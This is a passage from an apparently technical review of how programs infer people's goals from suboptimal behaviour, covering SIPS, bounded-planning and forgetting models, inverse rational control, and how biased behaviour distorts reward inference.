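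1. Draw a goal for each particle from the prior. With three gems and ten particles per gem, there are 30 particles, all with equal weight and no plan yet.
2. At each new time step, bring every particle up to date. If its plan already covers this step, take the next action from the plan. If the plan has run out, or doesn't fit the state the particle is in, draw a fresh budget and run the noisy search to extend it.
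3. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability of the observed state, given the state the particle predicted. The assumed noise in the observations is small, with a standard deviation of a quarter of a square. A particle that puts the agent one square away from where it really is therefore ends up with about 1/3,000 of the weight of one that got it right.
4. If a few particles hold most of the weight, resample: copy the heavy particles and discard the light ones. The algorithm does this when the effective number of particles (one divided by the sum of the squared weights) falls below a quarter of the total.
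5. After resampling, *rejuvenate* the particles by proposing changes to them. One kind of change replaces the goal with another, favouring goals close to the agent's present position, which can bring back a goal that the algorithm had dropped too early. The other kind finds roughly where a particle's predicted path departed from the observed one and plans again from there. A standard acceptance rule (Metropolis–Hastings) decides which changes to keep, so that they don't distort the posterior.

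The observer's probability for a goal is the share of the total weight that belongs to particles with that goal.

The second step saves most of the computation. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning works out a complete policy for every candidate goal before it observes the first action, while SIPS plans only a short way ahead and only for the particles that need it. MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals*, the laboratory's account of the research, compares this to watching a friend cook. You guess the next few steps, drop the guesses that don't match what your friend does, and guess a little further. In the same article, Vikash Mansinghka, one of the researchers, says that to infer people's goals "you don't need to think further ahead than they do".

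In one example, the agent wants the blue gem, which requires two keys. It picks up the first key, walks past the second, opens a door, and then turns back for the second key. SIPS at first favours the yellow gem, which is consistent with ignoring the second key, and switches to blue once the agent turns back. Human judges changed their minds at the same points, and their ratings correlated with those of SIPS at 0.99. A noisily rational observer, whose correlation with the human ratings was 0.80, kept a high probability on yellow even after the agent turned back, because it models backtracking as a fairly likely accident.

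### Accuracy and computing cost

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured accuracy on simulated agents to which they had assigned goals. Besides the gem maze, they used a task in which a taxi delivers a passenger, a block-stacking task called Block Words in which the agent spells one of five words, and a computer-security task with 20 possible sets of attacks on servers. The taxi task has 125 states and the security task has about 10³⁰.

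They compared SIPS with two versions of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, both of which assume noisy rationality. The ordinary version estimated the value of randomly sampled states, for up to 250,000 updates. The other had advance access to the test data and concentrated on the states that the agents would visit. This is impossible in real use, but it shows what the method could do if computation were not a problem. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after observing three-quarters of the behaviour, and its average computing time per observed step.

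| Task | SIPS | Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | The same, with advance access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, Keys & Gems (3 goals) | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Block Words (5 goals) | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Intrusion Detection (20 goals) | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

The ordinary version scored 33% in the maze and 5% in the security task, the same as guessing, because it had not finished working out its policies and so gave every goal the same probability. In the taxi task, where it did finish, it was faster and more accurate than SIPS. The main advantage of SIPS in this table is therefore that it can produce an answer at all when the number of states is huge. MIT CSAIL says SIPS is 20 to 150 times faster. Based on the average times in the table, it is roughly 15 to 180 times faster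 in the three larger tasks, but about 16 times slower in the taxi task.

The version with advance access ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS in all four tasks, but gave it a much lower probability in the three larger ones. In the security task, the average was 0.53, compared with 0.87 for SIPS. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say SIPS is more confident because it places the randomness in planning, so a few actions can reveal a whole plan. Discounting also contributed to the gap. The baseline used a reward of 1 for each goal, a discount factor of 0.9 per step, and β = 1. A correct step towards a gem 20 steps away is then worth 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, and a step the wrong way 0.9²² ≈ 0.10. A noisily rational agent would choose the correct step over the wrong one only 50.6% of the time, so observing the correct step gives almost no evidence about the agent's goal.

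SIPS had an advantage in these tests because the imperfect agents planned exactly as it assumes, with the same parameter values. With other kinds of agent, its accuracy in the maze ranged from 53% for agents that gave up searching much sooner to 90% for agents whose better heuristic accounted for walls. For noisily rational agents, it was 58% in the maze and 82% in Block Words.

### Mistaken goals and mistaken actions

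A plan can also go wrong because the agent briefly has the wrong goal in mind, or because it carries out an action incorrectly. Alanqary and colleagues added both kinds of mistake to the planning agent and kept SIPS for inference.

For *mistaken goals*, the agent has a small chance at each step of replacing its goal with a similar one. In Block Words, a similar goal has the same letters in a different order, so an agent that wants to spell "pear" may start building "paer". It then has the same chance at each step of returning to the original goal. A chance of 0.2 best fitted people's judgements, so a misspelling lasts five steps on average. For *mistaken actions*, the agent has a chance at each step (0.05 in the best fit) of replacing its planned action with a random choice from the other possible actions. *Mistaken plans* arise from the limited search, as before.

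In their maze example, an agent wants the red gem, which is behind two doors. The agent could first collect two more keys, but instead it uses its only key on the first door, walks up to the second, and is stuck. People named the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, even though they could see that the agent would never get it. The full model did the same. A short search tends to find moves like opening the first door, which brings the agent closer to the red gem if one ignores the second door.

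The noisily rational model's estimate of the goal shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one that the agent could still reach without a key. The model assumes that the agent has considered every consequence. Such an agent would hardly ever put the red gem out of its own reach, but if it wanted the yellow gem, wasting the key would have added only a few steps.

Once the tower spelled "paer", people and the full model inferred that the agent meant "pear". The same noisily rational model wrongly favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to build from there. Moving the blocks one by one from the top of "paer" onto a new tower reverses the letters and spells "reap" in four moves, while correcting the tower to "pear" takes six.

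### Two experiments with human judges

Alanqary and colleagues designed 16 animations for each task, divided into four groups. The maze groups showed efficient behaviour, plans that ended in irreversible failure, plans that required backtracking, and a few false steps. The Block Words groups showed efficient behaviour, misspellings, blocks stacked on top of others that the agent would need later, and blocks dropped or picked up by accident. The animations paused at intervals, and participants marked the goal or goals they thought most likely. Participants earned more money for putting more probability on the true goal.

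The researchers recruited 20 people for the maze and 32 for Block Words, and analysed the answers of 18 and 27 after excluding those who failed comprehension checks or scored too low. Maze participants each saw all 16 animations, and Block Words participants each saw ten. The full model's probabilities correlated with people's average judgements at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 in Block Words. The correlations were lower for the noisily rational model and for versions of the full model with one kind of mistake removed.

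The researchers chose each model's parameters to maximise this correlation, and the full model has more parameters to adjust. To check whether the extra parameters explained its lead, they compared the models across all the settings they tried, and the full model did better in nearly all of them. Extra flexibility also made little difference in a workshop version of the paper, where Alanqary and colleagues fitted the parameters separately to every animation and got correlations of 0.88 and 0.89.

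The noisily rational model performed best in the maze at β = 0.125, the lowest value tested. With a penalty of 1 per step, an agent with this β chooses a step in the right direction over one in the wrong direction only 56% of the time. Like the fixed-goal model of Baker and colleagues, the noisily rational model can account for bad plans only as noise.

The full model did less well when the results were separated by kind of mistake. In the maze, it did slightly worse on false steps than the noisily rational model and the version without limited planning. In Block Words, other models slightly outperformed it on both mistaken plans and mistaken actions. The noisily rational model did surprisingly well on mistaken plans, probably because the agent had to undo only one or two actions, which an observer can easily explain as random slips. The evidence for modelling limited planning therefore comes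 mostly from the maze, where a bad plan led to a long detour or a dead end.

After each of the last two animations, the researchers also asked whether the agent had made a mistake and, if so, what it was. Nobody reported a mistake where there was none. When there was one, participants noticed it 81% of the time in the maze and 70% of the time in Block Words, but they correctly identified action mistakes only 20% of the time. Alanqary and colleagues conclude that people don't need to recognise a mistake consciously to infer the goal. That may be right, but it is hard to square with their suggestion that people intuitively distinguish between kinds of mistake. People might use a vaguer idea, such as "that went wrong somehow", and still infer the same goals as a model with three separate sources of error.

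### Agreement with people is not accuracy

If people share a misconception about how others behave, a program with the same misconception built in will correlate better with their judgements than one without it. That is useful to a psychologist studying those judgements, but not to a household robot that has to find out what a person really wants.

In a small pilot study from the 2020 experiments, SIPS correlated with average human judgements at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for noisily rational inference with advance access. The study used ten maze animations, six of which showed inefficient or failed plans. (The number of participants is eight in the main text and five in the supplement.) On simulated agents with known goals, however, the same noisily rational method ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS did late in the behaviour.

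An older approach, plan recognition as planning, did better still. At each step it finds the shortest way to complete each goal, given what the agent has already done, and counts how many extra steps the agent will have taken compared with the best plan from the start. Each extra step lowers the goal's probability by a constant factor:

P(plan | goal) ∝ exp(−β × extra steps)

Given three-quarters of the behaviour, this method ranked the true goal first in every case except among the imperfect agents in the maze, where it did so 83% of the time, compared with 70% for SIPS. But it needed more computing time than SIPS, taking more than five minutes per step in the security task compared with about half a minute.

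The method's judgements after a failure were much less sensible, because it assumes that a route to every goal still exists. In one example, the agent wanted the blue gem and wasted its only key. The method then gave all three gems equal probability, including the red one, which it had already ruled out. In another, it picked the one gem that the agent could still reach. SIPS identified the blue gem in both. In the first example, it did so when the agent turned away from the keys it needed, two steps before the mistake became irreversible, so a helper could still have stepped in.

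These examples are the main evidence that SIPS can recover the goal behind a failed plan. The accuracy tests provide little evidence of this, because most of the tasks have no dead ends. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also ran those tests without the rejuvenation step, which they describe as necessary for failed plans.

Another test used plans from five people, who each worked through 15 maze problems and 15 Block Words problems with an assigned goal. SIPS ranked the assigned goal first in 79% of the maze problems and 73% of the Block Words problems, again from the first three quarters of the behaviour. Guessing would give 33% and 20%. These results are encouraging because nobody knew how these people planned. But the supplement describes saving a sequence of actions once the person had reached the goal, so the data probably contain few or no failures. A stronger test would assign goals to people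 in puzzles with dead ends, keep the failed attempts, and score the program against the assigned goals.

### Goals that are not on a list

All of these observers choose from a short list of goals that includes the right one. But a friend who gets up and goes to the kitchen could want almost anything. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) removed the list from Block Words. The goal could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which left between 145 and 807 possibilities. Simulating a plan for each one is slow, and people surely don't do it.

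After each action, the open-ended SIPS algorithm generates possible goals by using a simple statistical model of English spelling to complete the partial words on the table. If the agent puts "i" on top of "nk", the model may propose "pink". Inverse planning then checks the proposal against the agent's actions. Suppose the agent next puts "t" on top of the "p" block. The letters "ink" are still there, so a program that only completes words would keep proposing "pink". But an agent that wanted "pink" would not cover the block it needed next, so the particle filter lowers the weight of "pink" and soon drops it.

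The spelling model proposes some words more often than others, and the weights correct for this. A new particle's weight is the joint probability of the goal and the observed actions, divided by the probability of proposing that goal. If the model proposes one word ten times as often as another, the division makes each copy of that word count a tenth as much.

The agent model is simpler than the one Alanqary and colleagues used. Its search budget is limited but fixed, and its search isn't random. Errors come from a softmax choice of actions, and the agent never confuses its goal with a similar one.

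One hundred people typed in their guesses as they watched, with 50 people for each of 16 scenarios. The researchers discarded 175 of the 800 sets of responses in which participants never updated their guesses or never removed any. They measured similarity as the overlap between two sets of probabilities, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means the sets are identical. Open-ended SIPS scored 0.33 to 0.36 against human guesses, compared with 0.31 for exact inference over every possible word and 0.30 to 0.32 for word completion alone. Two random halves of the participants scored 0.44 against each other, so the model still does not capture a good deal of how people guess.

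Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reported accuracy separately, as the average probability that the observer assigns to the true word. The most human-like version, which used only two particles, had a similarity of 0.354 and an accuracy of 0.153. A version with ten particles and a slightly simpler way of proposing words was less human-like, at 0.317, but more accurate, at 0.184. Using A* search in the agent model raised accuracy to as high as 0.204 but fitted people's guesses slightly less well.

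A human-like model of goal inference also makes human mistakes. In one scenario the agent was spelling "chump", but its early moves suggested "jump" or "hump". Most people didn't think of "chump" until the last step, and open-ended SIPS with two particles didn't find it until then either. Exact inference, which considers every word from the start, gave "chump" a sizeable probability two steps earlier. A helper would do better to imitate exact inference in this case, if it had enough computing power. Exact inference took between 7 and 38 seconds per action, while open-ended SIPS took between 0.08 and 5 seconds.

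### Newer systems with open goals

Recent robotics research uses language models to propose candidate goals for open-ended tasks. Language models can also do the inverse planning itself. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, built a particle filter that infers the goals of people steering a robot arm with a joystick. A language model updates the list of possible goals as the scene changes. Once someone has opened the oven, for example, it may add "put food in the oven". The filter gives a goal more weight when the person pushes the joystick in the direction the robot would move to achieve it.

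The system also allows for the right goal being missing from its candidates. It never lets any goal's probability exceed 0.95, and if the joystick points away from what every candidate goal would require, the robot leaves the person in full control. In a test with twelve people, all of them succeeded by the third attempt on tasks for which the robot had no prepared skills, and 11 preferred the system to the alternatives, including steering unaided. The tasks were no faster than with unaided steering, but people spent less time at the controls. However, the system models human error only as a version of noisy rationality. If someone steers purposefully towards the wrong cupboard because of a bad plan, the robot will treat that as evidence that they want something from that cupboard.

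*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that uses a person's actions and speech to help them cook an unknown dish. The robot can ask a question when it is uncertain enough to justify the interruption. In 967 simulated sessions, it took about 3 unnecessary steps per session with questions and 5 without, compared with 11 to 13 for other methods. But the simulated cooks never made a mistake, and the researchers left imperfect human behaviour for future work.

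*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) allows for more than one level of error, since a demonstrator may choose an inefficient strategy, carry out a good one inefficiently, or both. A robot watches one to three demonstrations of a task, and a model that handles both images and text writes possible explanations as short programs, such as one for putting utensils upright in a pot in order of size. A planner then scores each explanation by how rational the demonstration would have been if that explanation were true. With one demonstration, the robot's success rate on new scenes was 34 percentage points higher than that of a similar system without this inference. But the formula gives zero probability to any movement that doesn't achieve the goal, so it can't account for the agent who wastes the key.

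Outside robotics, most research on goal recognition still assumes that agents are competent. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) notes that most earlier work assumes optimal behaviour. Its own agent follows the best path according to a private map of costs, which can look like a mistake to an observer without the map. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) addresses programs that rule out a goal after one unexpected action, such as when someone making soup picks up a plate. Its method instead ranks the possible goals by probability, but it too assumes that the agent's behaviour follows the model. In robot learning, *Act with Intent* (2026) describes a system that infers intentions only from successful demonstrations, and names learning from unsuccessful ones as a next step.

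## Can limits on thinking, memory and understanding be inferred as well?

The planning agents in the last section stop searching after a random number of states, and the observer has to assume in advance how large that number usually is. But people differ in how far they think ahead, and the same person thinks longer about some decisions than others. People also forget things and misunderstand how the world works. Several research groups have tried to infer these limits from behaviour, sometimes together with the person's goals.

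Much of this work draws on *computational rationality*, the theory that people choose as well as they can, given limits on their computation, memory and knowledge. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, give the example of someone who looks for a misplaced phone in several places that seem irrelevant to an onlooker. This may be the best search available to someone who has forgotten where they last used the phone.

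### How long did the agent think?

In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) treat the time an agent spends reasoning as a hidden quantity to infer. In their opening example, an agent in a maze goes to an orange star rather than a blue one when both are easy to find. In another maze, the orange star is no farther away but the route to it is harder to work out, and the agent settles for the blue one.

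Noisy rationality can't explain the switch, because the actions have the same values in both mazes and it ignores how hard those values are to discover. Limited search explains it. Suppose an agent that searches briefly picks orange 90% of the time in the easy maze and 10% of the time in the hard one, while an agent that searches longer picks it 90% of the time in both. An observer who starts with equal priors and sees the agent choose orange in the easy maze and blue in the hard one gives brief search a probability of 0.81/(0.81 + 0.09) = 0.9, and can still conclude that the agent prefers orange.

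To make this inference, the observer has to know what the agent would do with each possible amount of thought. Jacob and colleagues therefore model the agent's reasoning as an *anytime algorithm*, which improves its answer step by step and can give a usable answer whenever it stops. A maze search, for example, looks at the squares one move away, then two moves away, and so on. Stopping the search at different points models agents that want the same thing and reason in the same way but think for different lengths of time. A 20-step search includes all the shorter ones, so a program can evaluate every limit up to 20 steps in a single run.

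The probability of an action is then an average over budgets:

P(a|s) = Σ P(b|η) P(a|s, R, b)

Here b is the budget, R is the reward function, and η describes how often a person or group uses each budget. The program searches for the R and η that best explain the observed actions. If many people want the same thing, they share one R and differ only in η.

Jacob and colleagues first tested this on five simulated agents with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps, in mazes with five exits of unknown value. The program recovered the budgets almost perfectly. It predicted less than half of the agents' next moves, which Jacob and colleagues put down to errors in the inferred values of the exits. That is a significant weakness, because the values are what a helper would most want to know. (Some errors were also unavoidable, since the agents chose partly at random.)

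They then turned to human data, including 948 games in which a speaker described one of three colours so that a listener could pick it out. A literal speaker calls a purple patch "purple" even when another patch is also purplish, while a speaker who considers how the listener will interpret this may say "blue" instead. The budget is the number of rounds of this reasoning about the listener. In chess, it is the number of steps in a tree search through possible continuations. A neural network trained on about six million human moves supplied the initial evaluations of moves and positions that guide the search.

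The table shows how often each model correctly predicted the next move in the mazes and in chess, and the colour the speaker meant in the colour game. The rival model is noisy rationality, except in chess, where it is a model that infers how heavily players rely on first impressions instead of search.

| Data | No search or extra reasoning | Rival model | Inferred budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mazes | 5% | 20% | 44% |
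| Colours, players grouped by skill | 83.3% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Colours, rounds grouped by difficulty | 83.3% | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Chess, players grouped by rating | 42.1% | 43.8% | 44.2% |
| Chess, games grouped by time limit | 42.1% | 43.6% | 44.2% |

The large advantage in the mazes nearly disappears with real people. In chess it is 0.4 percentage points, or about 48 of the 12,040 test moves, and in one of the colour comparisons the inferred budget did worse than no extra reasoning.

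In the colour game, the program inferred that the least successful pairs had purely literal speakers, while the better ones had a mixture of literal speakers and speakers who considered the listener. In chess, the inferred budget rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time limit. The result for time limits is the most convincing, because people with more time presumably think for longer, and nothing in the program forced the budgets to reflect that. The opponent's rating adds less evidence, since online players usually face opponents of about their own strength. We also can't tell from chess whether a program can infer goals and limits together, because the goal is already known.

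*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway to infer both their reward function and how far ahead they looked. The program learns one reward function and several policies, each of which looks a different length of time ahead, from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds on the highway. It then learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation, so the same person can look further ahead at some moments than at others.

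Allowing for short-sightedness raised the share of correctly predicted actions on new episodes from 55% to 65% for pedestrians and from 63% to 72% for drivers, compared with a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. But it had little effect on the inferred reward function. The two methods' rewards correlated at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, similar to the correlation between two training runs of the same method.

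Plain imitation, which copies people's actions without inferring goals, predicted better still, at 69% and 79%. The case for inferring goals is that they may still hold when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark's high tax on new cars, which has varied so little that the effect of a cut can't be predicted from past behaviour alone. Economists instead estimated what car owners wanted and simulated their choices under other tax rates. Kim and colleagues tested on new episodes of the same tasks, so their results don't show whether the inferred foresight would help when circumstances change.

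Kim and colleagues also found that highway drivers who reported more impulsive behaviour on a questionnaire shifted their foresight more when close to the car in front (a correlation of 0.42 after adjusting for their score in the task). This would be outside evidence that the program measures something real, but the measure agreed poorly between training runs (0.17 to 0.28).

### What did the agent forget?

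An agent with unlimited time to think may still act on a faulty memory. The agents in Evans and colleagues' work could start with false beliefs, but they remembered everything they saw afterwards. Zhu and colleagues model an agent whose memories decay and which acts as well as it can on the belief its remaining memories support.

Forgetting changes how the agent has to update its belief. An agent with perfect memory combines its previous belief with the latest observation and can then discard the observation, because the belief already contains everything it needs. A forgetful agent can't do this. Suppose it saw a ball three steps ago, and the ball told it for certain that the goal was on the right. If it carried that certainty forward, losing the memory of the ball would make no difference. Zhu and colleagues' agent therefore recomputes its belief at each step from everything it currently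 remembers:

belief(s) = P(s | remembered observations and actions)

When the memory of the ball disappears, the agent goes back to thinking that left and right are equally likely. The change to an old memory has revised its belief, even though it has seen nothing new.

They tested the model in a T-maze, a classic test of working memory. The agent starts in a corridor. A room at the bottom contains an object, and the goal is the end of the T with the matching object. The agent sees only the squares next to it, and gets less reward the longer it takes. At every step, it loses each of its memories of the object with probability θ.

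With θ = 0, the agent takes one step down, sees the object and goes straight to the right end. With θ = 0.4, it looks for longer, because extra memories make it more likely that at least one survives. A single memory has a 0.6³ ≈ 0.22 chance of surviving three rounds of forgetting. With three memories that have been through three, four and five rounds, the chance that at least one survives is 0.37. With θ = 0.7, the agent forgets the object on the way and goes back to check. With θ = 1, looking is pointless, so it guesses.

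The observer has to work out both how forgetful the agent is and what it remembers at the moment. Zhu and colleagues use a *nested particle filter*. The outer particles are possible forgetting rates. Each one has its own set of inner particles, which are possible versions of what an agent with that rate now remembers. After each action, the filter does the following:

1. It applies a round of forgetting to every inner particle, at the rate of the outer particle it belongs to.
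2. It computes the belief that follows from each version of the memory, and the probability that an agent with this belief would have taken the observed action.
3. It multiplies each inner particle's weight by that probability. It multiplies the outer particle's weight by the average of these probabilities over its inner particles.

In a simplified case, an agent has one of two forgetting rates. By now, the chance that it has forgotten the object is 0.2 at the low rate and 0.8 at the high rate. An agent that has forgotten goes back to check with probability 0.8, and one that remembers does so with probability 0.05. The probability that the agent goes back is therefore 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20 at the low rate and 0.65 at the high rate. If the two rates started out equally likely, seeing this one action raises both the probability of the high rate, from 0.5 to 0.76, and the probability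 that the agent has forgotten the object, from 0.5 to 0.94.

In simulations with 11 possible forgetting rates, the error in the estimated rate fell by 90% within 45 steps and by 95% within 78. After 100 steps, the error averaged less than 0.01. Similar rates can be hard to tell apart at first. When the true rate was 0.4, the filter took a while to distinguish it from 0.6, because agents with those rates often act alike.

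Zhu and colleagues also trained an assistant that uses this filter. It is given the goal's location but not what the user remembers. It can say nothing, remind the user of something they saw earlier for a small penalty, or tell them what to do next for a larger one. The assistant learned to leave users alone when θ was 0.3 or less. It gave moderately forgetful users more reminders and advice, and the reminders tended to come just before the turn. It mostly gave direct advice to users with θ of 0.9 or more, since they would forget a reminder immediately.

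All of these users were simulated, and the observer already knew how the maze worked, what the users wanted and how forgetting operated. It only had to find the rate of forgetting. The users' reactions to help were also assumptions. They always believed reminders, and took advice only when they were unsure. Each user had also learned to act as well as possible with its own memory, so all of them were sophisticated in the sense used earlier for temptation. The model has no naive users, who overrate their memory, glance at the object once and walk off, as many real people probably do.

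### What did the agent misunderstand?

A person can also think carefully and remember everything but be wrong about what their actions do. A driver who brakes hard on ice wants to stop and expects the brakes to work as usual. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) developed a way to infer such expectations, which they call the person's internal dynamics model.

Their program first observes the person on tasks where the person's goal is known. It computes the value Q of each action as before, but replaces the true probability of reaching each next state with T, the probability the *person* gives it, which may be wrong. The program looks for a single T that makes the person's actions probable under noisy rationality across all the tasks, even though the reward R changes from one task to the next.

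Using several tasks is essential because, with only one target, the program can explain any action by inferring that the person thought it would lead there. If someone presses "left" when the target is on the right, and "right" when it is on the left, a belief that the buttons are swapped explains both presses, whereas a belief that every button leads to the first target does not.

Once the program has learned T, it can use it to infer what the person wants in new tasks. Reddy and colleagues tested this with simulated users who were wrong about which key moved them in which direction. A standard method that assumed the users knew the keys learned the wrong rewards. The same method learned accurate rewards when it used the inferred beliefs instead. A third method, which tried to learn rewards and beliefs at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

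The study with real people used Lunar Lander, a video game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Twelve people each played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it, in varying order. Without help, they crashed often and played as if gravity were weaker than it was. The program inferred that their actions would have suited a slower version of the game. It helped by calculating where each action would have taken the lander in that slower version and firing whichever thruster would take it there in the real game.

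With this help, players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

It's less clear that the program had found what the players believed. The assistance also cut the lander's average speed by 30%, which would help anyone, including a player who understands the physics perfectly but reacts slowly. The study compared assistance only with no assistance, so it can't show whether players improved because the program had inferred their beliefs or because the lander was slower. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the real one takes too much computation, in which case the apparent misunderstanding is really a limit on thinking.

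Neuroscientists have developed a similar approach called *inverse rational control*, which infers an animal's rewards and its picture of the world together. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) introduced it for foraging animals. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, extended it to continuous movement. They call an animal "rational but not optimal" if it acts well according to a flawed picture of the world.

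In the test task, a "firefly" flashes on the ground, and the agent has to steer to where it was and stop. The agent can judge its own movement only from how the ground seems to flow past. If it believes it is moving faster than it is, it will stop too soon. The program trains one neural network to act well under every combination of rewards and beliefs in a given family, then searches for the combination that makes the recorded path most probable. Because the agent's perceptions can't be observed, the program samples many possible ones and averages over them. It closely recovered the rewards and beliefs of a simulated agent from 500 short paths.

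This is a better result than Reddy and colleagues got when they tried to learn rewards and beliefs together, but the problem was also more constrained. The program had to find a limited set of numbers in a model whose form it already knew, and the simulated agent came from the same family of models.

In *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder*, Chen, Noel and colleagues (2026) applied inverse rational control to autistic and non-autistic people doing a task of this kind in virtual reality. The two groups performed similarly overall but took different paths. Earlier models had assumed that both groups had the same goal. Inverse rational control drops that assumption, so differences in behaviour can be explained by what people value as well as by how they perceive or move.

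### When does a limit explain an error?

An obvious weakness of computational rationality is that one can invent a limit or a false belief that would make almost any action sensible. In the single-target case, saying that someone who walks away from the target thought they were walking towards it only redescribes the error. The explanation is more informative if the same false belief also has to account for what they do when the target is somewhere else.

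Some of the evidence meets this standard. *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* (Golub, Yu and Chase, 2015) studied monkeys that controlled movement through a brain-machine interface. A mismatch between the monkeys' internal models and the actual interface explained about 65% of the movement errors. A theory that could fit any error would have explained all of them. The chess budgets also do more than relabel bad moves, because they grow when players have more time.

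The evidence is weaker when the same behaviour could result from different limits, or from a preference. Someone who goes back to check that the stove is off may have forgotten turning it off, or may remember it well but care a great deal about being certain. Zhu and colleagues' observer would infer a poor memory, because it takes the person's preferences as given. A reminder might help distinguish the two explanations, since a forgetful person could then carry on, while an anxious one might go back anyway.

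It is also unclear how much the word "rational" adds. In its literature review, *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) mentions the economist Radner's distinction between two kinds of model. One adds the costs of observing, remembering and computing to an otherwise standard search for the best action. The other departs further from that search and describes bounded rationality in a stronger sense.

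The T-maze agent belongs to the first kind, so at every step it has to rebuild its belief from its whole remembered history and plan around its own future forgetting. This takes more computation than an agent with perfect memory would need, whereas a person with a poor memory is unlikely to compensate with extra calculation.

Jacob and colleagues assume that their agents run out of time, but not that they use it well. A stricter theory, rational metareasoning, says that people also choose how much to think. According to *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control*, this means selecting computations to get as much reward as possible from a limited amount of computation. The chess results fit that theory, but they fit equally well with players who think until they run out of time.

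Other errors are hard to trace to any limit. The smoker who regrets every cigarette knows what cigarettes do, remembers wanting to quit, and has had plenty of time to think. There could still be a hidden limit, such as difficulty imagining future rewards, which can mimic hyperbolic discounting. This can be tested if the limit should also affect the person's other decisions, or change when circumstances do. Kim and colleagues suggest testing foresight this way, by having the same person do a task with and without time pressure. If the program is measuring how far ahead people look, its estimate should change with the pressure.

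## How much does a wrong model of the person cost, and can irrationality help?

An observer that blames an error on the wrong limit, or treats it as random noise, may draw the wrong conclusion about what the person wants. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulations to measure how much such mistakes matter for several biases. They also found, unexpectedly, that an observer that knows about a bias can sometimes learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one.

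### Biases as changes to one equation

Psychologists describe some biases with formulas and others only in words, which makes them hard to compare. Chan and colleagues expressed them all as changes to the *Bellman update*, a standard way to compute the value V of each state for an ideal planner:

Vᵢ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′|s,a) [r(s,a,s′) + γVᵢ(s′)]

All values start at zero, and each round recomputes them from the round before. After one round, a state's value reflects only the next reward. After two rounds, it reflects the next two, and so on until the values stop changing. An ideal planner then takes the action with the highest value. To create a biased person, Chan and colleagues changed only one part of the update.

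| Part of the update | Bias | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Random errors | An average that gives better actions more weight (noisy rationality) |
| Transition probabilities P | Illusion of control | Pⁿ, rescaled to sum to 1 |
| Transition probabilities P | Optimism or pessimism | P × exp(ω × value of the outcome), rescaled to sum to 1 |
| Reward r | Loss aversion, from prospect theory | log(1 + gain) for gains, −c log(1 + loss) for losses |
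| Sum of present and future reward | Caring mostly about the best moment | The larger of r and (1−α)r + αV |
| Discounting | Myopia | A smaller γ, or only h rounds of the update |

They included hyperbolic discounting as a third way to change how the person weighs the future.

Suppose someone walking on ice goes where they intend with probability 0.8 and slips sideways with probability 0.2. With n = 2, they believe they will stay on course with probability 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94. An optimist with ω = 0.5 who has an even chance of getting 4 or nothing acts as if the chance of getting 4 were 0.88. A loss-averse person with c = 2 turns down a coin toss to win 10 or lose 5, because the win feels like log 11 ≈ 2.4 and the loss like −2 log 6 ≈ −3.6. A myopic person who stops planning after four rounds ignores rewards more than four steps away.

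### The cost of assuming random errors

Chan and colleagues tested these biases on simulated people because a real person's reward function is unknown, so inferences can't be checked against it. They generated 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states had rewards, each with four possible values, giving 4³ = 64 possible reward functions. The observer watched 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and computed the exact posterior over all 64, so any failure was due to the behaviour or the observer's model of it, not to approximations in the calculation.

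They scored the observer by its *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower is better. An observer that ignores the behaviour gives each possible reward function a probability of 1/64 and scores 4.2. An observer that has almost ruled out the true one, giving it a probability of only 0.001, does worse and scores 6.9.

When the observer treated biased people as noisily rational, its inferences could be worse than no inference at all. Using the wrong model harmed the inferences far more than differences between the biases did. In one example, a myopic person in a small grid walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for them to take into account. The observer assumes that they considered both and concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one.

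Part of the damage came from the observer's overconfident assumption that β = 10, which treats people as quite reliable. With β close to zero, the observer would have learned almost nothing from people's behaviour, but it couldn't have done much worse than if it had ignored that behaviour.

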